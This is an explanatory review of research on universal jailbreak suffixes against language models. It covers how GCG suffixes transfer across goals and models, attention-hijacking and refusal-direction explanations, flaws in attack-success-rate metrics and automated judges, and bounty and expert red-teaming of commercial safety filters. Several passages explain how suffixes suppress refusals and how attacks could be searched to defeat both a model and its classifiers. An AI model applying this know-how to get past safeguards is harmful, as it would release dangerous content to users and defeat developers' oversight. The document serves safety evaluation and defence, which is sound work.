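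The researchers also trained a model that makes the explanation more convincing. They took the version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on responses from the resistant chat version. The copy learned to refuse, giving harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 1.0% for the resistant Starling model. A test using only plain requests would have ranked the copy as safer than Starling, but GCG broke the copy within the first few steps of the search.

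The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They argue that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist. The papers disagree more about direct attacks on Llama-2, where Zou and colleagues' 84% came from a single suffix. Meade and colleagues used a stricter judge and more varied goals, and ran each search three times. When they searched for a trigger on both Llama-2 models together, two of the three searches produced one that worked on no goals. Someone who ran only one of those two searches could easily have concluded that the models had no such weakness.

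Meade and colleagues' results support the earlier paper on how well triggers generalize across goals. They made triggers using 25 goals. On the four fine-tuned models they discuss in detail, a trigger that worked at all usually worked broadly. The triggers did even better on 25 unseen goals from the same benchmark, and they also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not included.

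### Universal suffixes found by accident

Ordinary per-input testing might find universal attacks without looking for them if a suffix made for one goal often works on many. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* provides the best evidence on this because it tested every suffix on every goal. The experiment used 741 goals and 1,200 GCG suffixes, each made for a single goal on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model.

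Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the goals (at least 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. So accidental breadth is common, but none of the 1,200 suffixes would count as universal at a threshold of 75%. Breadth also varies a great deal between models. In a smaller experiment, suffixes made for a single goal had an average breadth of 2.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, 11.2% on Gemma2-2B and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

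The tester still has to notice that a suffix is broad. Retrying each suffix on ten other goals, as with systems A and B, would catch most of the broad ones. A suffix with 30% breadth has a 97% chance of working at least once, compared with 18% for one with 2% breadth. More tries can then filter out narrow suffixes that worked by chance.

Testers usually retry only their successful suffixes, if any, so they may miss failed ones that would work on other goals. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) made 100 suffixes for each of 100 goals on four open models. Some suffixes failed on their own goal but worked on others. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-1B, they made 2,000 suffixes for 20 goals and tried every suffix on every goal, which gave 552 successes. At most 552 suffixes could therefore have worked on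 their own goal, so at least 72% failed on theirs. A tester running per-input attacks would discard those suffixes without trying them on other goals.

A search aimed at many inputs from the start can do much better. *FlipJev* (2026) studied models that return a decision of a fixed type, such as a category for a document, instead of free text. It searched for one suffix on each of nine datasets, trying up to 5,000 candidates for each. These suffixes changed the decision on 114 of 264 new documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. Searching separately for each document, with 2,000 queries per document, changed 32%. On one dataset, the shared suffix changed 63% of decisions, compared with 5% for the separate searches.

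The universal attack also beat the per-document attack on Llama-2, which seems odd because the per-document attack is tailored to its target. One possible reason is that a single document gives the search little feedback. A candidate that fails on one document may look no better than any other failure, but one that works on five documents out of fifty gives the search a partial success to improve. The advantage isn't general, since per-document search did at least as well on five of the nine datasets.

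### Why some suffixes generalise

The first explanations of why universal triggers work focused on meaning. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, a 2023 paper, examined triggers for GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the model represented them similarly to the text they were meant to produce. The paper hypothesizes that the model therefore processes a trigger that looks like gibberish to a person as ordinary hostile text, and continues it. This explanation fits GPT-2, which simply continues text, better than it fits a model that would otherwise refuse.

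*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* later traced GCG's effect to the flow of information inside the model just before it replies. A chat model receives the user's message followed by a few fixed markers that signal the start of its turn. Information from the message reaches these markers through attention, the mechanism by which each position in a text draws on earlier positions. When the researchers blocked information from the suffix from reaching the markers, the jailbreak nearly always failed. Copying the attention output at the markers from successful attacks into failed ones made most of the failed attacks succeed.

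They then measured how much of what arrives at the last marker comes from the suffix. If Y is the total that attention adds at that position and Y_s is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's share is

⟨Y_s, Y⟩ / ‖Y‖²

where the angle brackets denote the dot product, which measures how far two lists of numbers point the same way. The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the share of other suffixes, including jailbreak instructions written by hand, and in some layers of the model the request's own contribution almost disappeared. The model still answers the request, so it must be able to draw on it again once the reply is under way. By then, presumably, the point at which it would have refused has passed.

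Suffixes with a larger share tended to be more universal. The rank correlation across 350 suffixes was a moderate 0.55, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. It held even among refused attempts alone, so it isn't just a side effect of success. Interventions also support the link. Adding a reward to the objective for drawing attention to the suffix made single-goal suffixes more universal. Damping the strongest 1% of these connections cut the success rate of a set of GCG attacks from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points or less.

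Ball and colleagues approached the question through the refusal direction. To find it, they averaged a model's internal numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and took the difference, v. If a(x) stands for the internal numbers after request x, the dot product of a(x) and v indicates how strongly the model registers the request as one to refuse. The "push" of a suffix s is the amount by which it lowers this figure:

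push = ⟨a(x), v⟩ − ⟨a(x + s), v⟩

Ball and colleagues compared nearly a million pairs of suffixes and goals on each model, excluding the goal each suffix was made for. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 4 times as high on Llama-3.2 and 35 times as high on Llama-2. Similarity in meaning between the original goal and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation on every model.

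This helps explain how a suffix made for one goal can work on an unrelated one. If the suffix mainly weakens the model's tendency to refuse, the subject of the request should matter little. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) similarly found that suffixes optimised on several goals at once also worked on categories of harm that the search had not included, though generally less often. But a model that doesn't refuse may still not give a useful answer. In one test, a suffix removed the stock phrases of refusal from 95.5% of responses, while a judge that looked for harmful content counted only 45.5% as jailbreaks.

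The push is also not enough to make an attack succeed reliably. When Ball and colleagues added it to GCG's objective on Llama-3.2, the share of successful pairs rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting and fell below 1.4% when they weighted it too heavily.

### Shared weaknesses and the limits of transfer

A suffix that exploits how one model represents text should also work on another model that represents text similarly. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this on 20 open models with 10,329 attack inputs, which combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 goals. To compare two models, it used 10,000 harmless prompts and identified which ones had similar internal representations in each model. The more these groupings overlapped, the more similar it rated the models.

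An attack's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would succeed on a similar model, but only sometimes a good guide for less similar models. Angell and colleagues then made some models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Attacks made on the retrained model worked better on the model it had imitated. This is stronger evidence than the correlation that similarity helps attacks transfer. It should also worry developers, because an attacker could collect harmless answers from a commercial model for this kind of training without raising suspicion.

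*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026), which used GCG attacks and another measure of similarity, found that within a family of models, such as the Llama models, more similar pairs shared many more weaknesses (a rank correlation of 0.91). Between families, the correlation was −0.34. Similarity may therefore predict transfer well within a family but poorly between families, which would make it less useful for estimating the risk to a closed commercial model.

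They also built a defence on the idea by training a model, without showing it any attacks, so that its internal representations of harmful requests became less like another model's. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of 2,000 GCG attacks, nearly all of them made on other models, fell from 36% to 1.1%. The success rate of suffixes made for one goal and tried on others fell from 51% to 1.8%. The same change reduced transfer both between models and between goals, which suggests that the two have a common cause. An attacker with full access to the defended model could still sometimes succeed. On Llama-3, an attack that reframes the request in ordinary language still worked on 42% of goals, compared with 50% before.

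Image attacks are the clearest case of attacks that work for many goals but not on many models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* describes an attack that optimises an image and text together so that the pair works on many harmful requests, much as the first universal patterns worked on many photographs. But Gupta and colleagues discuss two groups of researchers who could not get image jailbreaks to transfer between models that read both images and text. Gupta and colleagues succeeded only when the models' internal representations of images were closely aligned. Their text suffixes seemed to transfer best between models built on the same language model.

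### Suffixes and the safeguards of 2026

The 2025 and 2026 jailbreak experiments described above used open models without the filters that surround a commercial product. They don't show how often a GCG suffix would get past the full safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and the 2023 results on commercial systems are too old to show this either.

The original kind of suffix is likely to do badly against external classifiers. It leaves the harmful request in plain view, so a classifier on the input can still detect it, and the string of odd characters is itself a warning sign. If the model does comply, a second classifier can check the answer. GCG's objective doesn't include evading either check. Angell and colleagues recommend external classifiers because developers can inspect and upgrade them separately from the model whose weaknesses the attack exploits.

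However, a classifier is also a model, and universal attacks on classifiers are older than universal jailbreaks. *FlipJev* found suffixes that changed the decisions of a model built only to make decisions, without access to its internals. The search took thousands of queries, which a provider might notice, and changing a document's category may be easier than getting a request for a weapon past a filter trained to catch it. Testing a current product with suffixes from 2023 would therefore reveal little about the risk. A more informative test would search for a single suffix that defeats both the model and its filters, and would give testers the filters' scores to guide the search.

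## What an attack success rate measures

Researchers use "attack success rate" for several different quantities. Some of these come out the same whether one attack produced all the successes or each goal needed its own attack. So if a search found one suffix that defeated a model and its filters on nearly every request, the attack success rate in the paper about it might not show this.

### One name for several quantities

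Let p(a, g) be the probability that one attempt with attack a achieves goal g, and let a_g be the attack that the tester used for goal g. Three quantities often go by the name "attack success rate":

- One attempt per goal: the average over g of p(a_g, g)
- At least one success in K attempts: the average over g of 1 − (1 − p(a_g, g))^K
- Best single attack: the largest value, over all attacks a, of the average over g of p(a, g)

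The second formula assumes K independent attempts with the same attack. If the attempts are independent but each uses a different attack, the chance that all K fail on a goal is the product of their separate chances of failure.

Only the best-attack rate reliably reveals a universal attack, because it is the highest average success that any single attack achieves over all the goals. A rate that needs only one success per goal combines successes from different attacks, so it can be high even when no single attack works on many goals. The one-attempt rate reveals a universal attack only if the tester used the same attack on every goal, in which case it equals that attack's breadth across the goals.

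Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show with figures how much the three can differ in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches a model a cipher through examples and then sends the request in that cipher. They made 36 configurations by varying how many letters the cipher left unchanged and how many examples the model saw, and tried each configuration on the same 100 goals.

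| Model | Average configuration | Best configuration | At least one of 36 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A paper on Llama-3.1-8B could truthfully report 3%, 17% or 43% from the same 3,600 responses. For Qwen, 36 configurations together covered 85 goals, so a reader who saw only the 85% could tell only that the best configuration covered between 3 and 85 goals. It covered 52, which falls short of a 75% threshold.

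On Mistral, two configurations do pass that threshold, at 81% and 80%, but both left all 26 letters unchanged, so they were hardly ciphers. Maple and colleagues give no success rate for plain requests, and some of the 81% may be requests Mistral would have answered anyway. Trying 36 configurations also means 36 attempts, so part of the gap between the last two columns might have appeared if the researchers had rerun the best configuration 36 times.

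The best-attack rate tends to be too high when the tester picks the best attack and scores it on the same goals. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this from scoring the chosen attack on new goals. Suppose that each of 1,000 attacks works on a random 10% of all possible goals, and a tester tries them all on 20 goals. There is about a 90% chance that the highest-scoring attack works on seven or more, which would make it appear to work on at least 35% of all goals. Testing that attack on new goals would expose the mistake.

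Researchers have no agreed labels for these quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of goals on which at least one attempt works, while another uses it for the success rate of the best single attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calculates the attack success rate by dividing jailbroken conversations by total conversations, and describes this as the definition in standard benchmarks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that counts goals with at least one success. If an attacker succeeds in one out of ten conversations on every goal, the first calculation gives 10% and the second gives 100%.

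### When a comparison is fair

Chouldechova and colleagues borrow a framework from the social sciences, where researchers often measure things they can't observe directly. The threat model specifies the goals, the success criteria and the attacker's conditions. The tester adds an aggregation rule for combining the results of individual attempts into a single rate. Together, the threat model and the rule define a true attack success probability, and the published rate is only an estimate of it.

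Two published attack success rates can be compared if the quantities they estimate are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial. If the two-year survival rate on a new drug were higher than the three-year survival rate on an old one, that would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

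Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, which introduced the Generation Exploitation attack. The attack doesn't change the request, but varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper reported a success rate of 0.89 on Llama-2-13B-Chat, compared with 0.31 for GCG. For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring program chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG ran for 500 steps, and the judge saw a single response to the final suffix.

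If every response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Even a 0.56% chance of success per response would produce the reported rate of 0.89. The two published rates therefore can't establish which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes from its 500 steps succeeded. GCG might still have lost under that test.

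They then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to see whether the settings mattered. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model chooses words. For most settings, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the requests that gained a small chance became more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

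Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using an elaborate jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per goal, but they gave the plain requests only one attempt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate was 31% for the plain requests, 88% for the best jailbreak, and below 60% for most of the others. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The comparison is approximate, because the two teams used different judges and 2.0 is a very high temperature.

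The 0.83 is also a weaker measure of danger than it seems, because many of the 160 requests were not really harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They judged seven borderline and two acceptable. A list like this can still show that repetition rivals the jailbreaks, since both were tested on the same requests, but it's a poor basis for judging how unsafe the model is.

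Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 50 requests from AdvBench and a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. When they sampled one response per request from Llama-2-7B, none of their three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases found at least one success for every request, a trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions found one for 50%. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Even 42% is far above zero, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

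### How rankings change with more attempts

A fair comparison of two attacks at one number of attempts may not hold at another. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack that did worse with one attempt was ahead by the 15th.

Attacks can improve at different rates because goals differ in difficulty. Feng and colleagues model the chances of success on different goals with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the share of goals with at least one success in n attempts, their forecast for a larger number N is

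1 − R(N) ≈ (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^b

The exponent b is smaller when more goals have a near-zero chance of success, and a smaller b means that the success rate rises more slowly with additional attempts. If 100 attempts per goal break 60% of the goals and b is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If every goal were equally difficult, 1,000 attempts would break more than 99.9% of them.

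In tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. This could greatly reduce the computation testers need. However, the model assumes every goal has some chance of success, so its forecast always approaches 100% as attempts increase, which may be wrong for goals that a filter blocks completely. The method also treats each attempt as a fresh draw of the attack, the response and the verdict. It therefore forecasts how much an attacker gains by trying repeatedly, but can't show whether any single sampled attack would have worked on every goal.

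Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna-7B. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, scored 32% with one response per goal. A rewriting attack, which asks the model itself to rephrase the request, scored 64% with up to 25 responses. When both were limited to five responses, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. DeepInception's gain fits with goals varying in difficulty, because if every goal had the same 32% chance, five independent tries would break about 85% of them rather than 66%.

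### How judges bias the rate

Everything so far has assumed that the judge is right. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens when it isn't. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge counts, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is

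TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet one system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46. These figures imply that the judge catches 90% of the real successes on the first system but also counts 30% of the failures, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly counts 16%. A single accuracy figure hides the difference. A tester who knows both error rates for each system can correct for them:

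α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But the tester needs human labels for a sample of responses from each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking papers rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model.

By the human labels that Wan and colleagues collected, GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama-2 and Llama-3 (4.2% and 5.0%). A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama-3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator counted as failures. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool scores only the response, not the request, and presumably flagged the refusals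 because of their subject. Someone who used only one of these automated judges could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

False positives distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. Llama Guard 3, another classifier in the same experiment, missed three of the 48 successes in 1,040 responses and counted 2% of the failures as successes. With 992 failures, that 2% added 20 false successes, so the measured rate was 6.3% when the true rate was 4.6%. On a well-defended system, where real successes are rarer, most of the apparent successes could be false.

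Some disagreements may reflect different standards rather than errors. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The cutoff on a scale can also change the result. When one judge scored responses for harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% counting scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% counting only scores of 5. The human labels came from one annotator, who required a plausible harmful consequence for fake news but not for weapons, so another annotator might have labeled some responses differently.

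A judge's errors can also depend on the attack, which could make a useless attack look universal. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages with little written material, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and kept the best result for each goal. Across three models, the attack's success rate was 96.0% when judged by a search for refusal phrases, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7%, the lowest, when judged by the language model with detailed scoring instructions. They found that 31 of 50 final responses from Vicuna only translated the request back into English. If an attack makes a model respond in the same irrelevant way to everything, a judge that counts one such response as a success will probably do so for every goal.

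Repeated sampling also gives a judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly counts each failed response as a success with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% error rate produces a false success on about 39.5% of goals after 50 responses. After 392 responses, the figure is 98%, the same as a real 1% chance of success per response would produce. Real errors probably cluster on certain goals and add up more slowly, but a judge that seems accurate on single responses may still be unreliable when accepting any one of hundreds counts as a success.

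*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. Those labels cover only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so they leave out the easy refusals. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the best judge agreed closely with the annotator, and all eight judges agreed with each other on 928 of the 1,040 responses, leaving 112 in dispute. The two results are compatible because a judge can be right about nearly all responses and still do badly on the doubtful ones.

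Those doubtful responses often decide the result for Best-of-N, an attack that may try 10,000 randomly altered versions of one request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest rate to the lowest. The correction is rough because a goal with several flagged responses is more likely to include a real success than a goal with one. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

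A stricter aggregation rule can guard against chance verdicts. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counts an attack as successful on a goal only if the judge labels the result harmful in all k evaluations. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's randomness turned off, the rates didn't fall at all, so the drop came from the judge changing its verdicts and not from the attacks working only some of the time. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, though the test set had only ten prompts. Requiring an attack to succeed across repeated model responses as well would suit universal attacks, because someone who copies a jailbreak wants it to work every time.

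### What a paper would have to publish

To work out how broadly the best attack works, readers need to know how many goals each attack was tried on and how many it achieved. Publishing the full table of attacks and goals is better, because readers can then apply their own universality threshold, separate the goals by domain, or pick the best attack on half the goals and check it on the rest. Each cell should give the number of attempts and successes. The table should include attacks that failed on their own goal and leave untried combinations blank rather than marking them as failures.

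Maple and colleagues ask papers to report part of this: the success rate of every configuration and the share of goals that at least one configuration achieves. They point out that papers that report several configurations usually omit which goals each one achieved, so readers can't calculate the combined coverage. Most papers on per-input attacks, by contrast, report the combined coverage but not the breadth of any one attack.

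The reporting checklist from Nguyen and colleagues is more detailed. It includes every prompt and response in order, the outcome for each request, and a baseline that gives plain requests as many attempts as the attack had. Following the checklist would make most of the comparisons above easier to check, but it wouldn't provide results for combinations that nobody ran.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a public benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours that comes close to providing the data needed to measure breadth. Its public archive stores the prompt, the response and the judge's verdict for each method and behaviour. If a method uses one fixed template, a reader can calculate the template's breadth by counting the successes. In a method such as PAIR, a language model writes and refines a new prompt for each goal, so the archive has one prompt per goal and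 no results for that prompt on the other 99. The archive therefore doesn't include the breadth of those prompts, though anyone with the same open model could measure it by running them.

HarmBench, whose full set contains 400 harmful requests, has also released its attack strings. Chao and colleagues first wrote that it had not, and corrected this in a later version of their paper. The strings alone don't show which attacks worked on which requests, but other researchers can use them to test the missing combinations of attack and request on open models. They can't do this for a closed model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn.

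Developers' reports usually give less detail. OpenAI reports a 91.5% refusal rate for Astra on cybersecurity attacks, but nobody outside the company can tell from that figure whether the successful attempts came from many unrelated prompts or from a few templates that would work on almost any request.

A developer with good reason not to publish working jailbreaks could still publish the table, identifying each attack by a code number and each goal by its domain. Readers could then see how broad the best attack was. They couldn't rerun the attacks to verify the results, so they would have to trust the developer or an independent tester with access to the full records. Even with 1,000 attacks and 100 goals, the table would fit in a small file. Most of the extra work would be running the combinations that a per-input test skips, though retesting only the successful attacks would avoid most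 of it.

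## How people search for universal jailbreaks

Per-input tests don't measure how broadly a jailbreak works, but some developers pay people to look for broad ones. They set a list of forbidden questions and offer a reward to anyone who finds a single jailbreak that gets the model to answer all of them.

### Anthropic's private bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran such a test on an early version of Anthropic's filters. They invited 405 of the 800 people who applied through HackerOne, a company that manages bounty programmes, and about 183 actively took part. Participants had two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions its jailbreak got the model to answer, so every report filled a whole row of the attack-goal table.

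To grade the answers, the researchers first asked a model without safety training the same questions and turned the main points of its replies into a checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as that model's average reply. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more. A real attacker would get less help, since a non-expert can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

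The researchers estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that the search took 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. No jailbreak got past the filters on all ten questions. One report appeared to show one that did, but only because a software fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged a reply. The researchers attribute that result to the deployment, not the classifier. The distinction matters for improving classifiers, but a test of the whole product should count the result because an attacker would have had the answers either way.

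The filters in this test were also too strict to use. They would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, and filters that strict will block many attacks too. An answer earned full credit at half the detail, so participants had no financial reason to look for a jailbreak that drew out more. The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, a rate that may not have interested the most skilled attackers.

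The hours spent probably overstate how hard participants tested the system. Sharma and colleagues sent a random 10% of the prompts to a model with no safety training or filters. Only about 16% drew an answer that passed, probably because participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that they were asking for something else. Safety training lowered the figure to about 14%, and the filters lowered it to 0.5%.

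For a later version of the filters, the researchers also used a program to test how broadly jailbreaks worked. They combined many known techniques into thousands of jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons, and fewer than 5% succeeded. They also report that no single transformation of the questions produced answers to all ten. Papers seldom include this second result, which is more informative about universal attacks than the 5% figure. It is still a weak test, because the filters would pass even if one transformation worked on nine of the questions.

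### The public demonstration

Anthropic's public demonstration, a contest with eight questions about chemical weapons, ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and they held more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. All four successes at passing all eight questions came on the sixth and seventh days, so a five-day contest would have recorded none. The first participant to pass every question won $10,000, and another won $20,000 for the only clearly universal jailbreak.

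Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could check every answer with an automatic grader, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, though it could update a real product's filters in response to an attack. But a real attacker doesn't have to stop after seven days. The grader's mistakes probably mattered little. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes.

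The private and public results seem to conflict, but two equally strong systems could easily have produced them. Suppose that a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, and that success is equally likely in any hour. A search of 4,720 hours would then find nothing with probability

e^(−4,720/3,700) ≈ 0.28

The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and feedback to participants, so hours alone are a poor basis for comparing them.

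### Comparing four versions of the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic's researchers published in January 2026, reports bounty results for four versions of the filters. Participants now had eight questions, and an attack that passed on at least six counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Some versions faced far more attempts than others, so the paper compares them by high-risk vulnerabilities per query.

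| Version | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The last-generation version filters inputs and outputs separately, while the exchange classifier evaluates each reply together with the request. The two-stage version saves computation by using a small classifier to select exchanges for a larger one to examine. The production version replaces the small classifier with a check on the model's internal activations. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming that findings follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events.

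On these figures, the exchange classifier cut the rate by more than half, but two findings are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. The 95% interval for its expected number of findings runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Even if both versions were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of their 15 combined findings about a quarter of the time.

The evidence is stronger when the newer versions are pooled: they had eight high-risk findings in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation. If both groups were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large, in the same direction, would occur just under 5% of the time. The newer filters are therefore probably better as a group, but the counts are too small to rank them against each other.

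Even this may be too confident. The calculation treats findings as independent, but someone who finds one broad attack can often produce a variant of it. Conditions also changed partway through, when Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions for the two-stage and production versions and showed participants the old ones and their checklists. This should have made good attacks easier to develop. Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, with more money for universal attacks and less for narrower ones. The lower rewards may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, which still count as high-risk.

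Four attacks got answers to all eight questions on the last generation, and they took a reported average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack did so on the exchange classifier, and it took a reported 100 hours. These figures leave out the time of people who found nothing, so they understate the effort behind each discovery. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak.

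The results depend heavily on who is searching. In 569,000 queries, no participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage version answer every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of the same system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, which Anthropic's researchers mention only in a footnote. The table's rates therefore reflect what these participants found for these rewards, and a better-equipped attacker may find more. The researchers thank three outside organisations for testing various versions but give no expert result for the production version, so its clean result comes only from bounty participants.

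### What the rewards pay for

When Anthropic announced the result of its private bounty, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. His objection applies more to Anthropic's headline than to the bounty, which paid according to the number of questions answered.

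OpenAI has moved further towards paying only for universal jailbreaks. For ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks, it offered $25,000 for clearing the questions with one prompt and $10,000 for clearing them with several, and it later offered the same rewards for GPT-5. By the time of GPT-5.5, it no longer listed a reward for using several prompts, though it could still make smaller awards for partial success. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), the contest became a continuing private programme in July 2026, and the reward for a universal jailbreak doubled to $50,000.

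Dropping the $10,000 reward removes a useful comparison. If one team clears every question with several prompts but nobody clears them all with a single prompt, the system probably resembles system A, where each goal needs its own attack. If nobody has a reason to try several prompts, a contest without a winner could mean either that the questions are hard to clear even individually or that they are hard to clear only with a single prompt.

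In the rules for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI also promised the full reward only for the first universal jailbreak. This is enough to learn whether one exists, but anyone who finds another has less reason to report it, so the number of reports would be a poor guide to how many exist. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which prevents them from publishing what they find.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company also dedicated over 700,000 GPU-hours to finding universal jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI later wrote that it had improved its filters' coverage of the universal jailbreaks these searches found. The refusal rate on its cybersecurity jailbreaks rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra, though such rates don't measure how broadly each jailbreak works.

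### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, requires the jailbreak to reliably draw out forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards. The institute's team found one for every system it had tested.

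Davies's comparison of ten minutes with over seven hours comes from this work. Both tests covered biological misuse, which developers defend against unusually well. The stronger model required a new attack, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop one.

Two searches are very little data, but the gap between them is large. Suppose that the two models were equally hard to break and that an expert's chance of success was the same in every minute. The probability that the second search would last at least r times as long as the first is then

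1/(1 + r)

For a fortyfold gap, this is about 2.4%, so the improvement is probably real. The calculation assumes that nobody chose the pair for its contrast, but the institute has studied more than 30 systems, and a pair with a large gap is easier to find among that many.

Progress has also been uneven. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some very recent models. Even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain requests without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort developers put into them.

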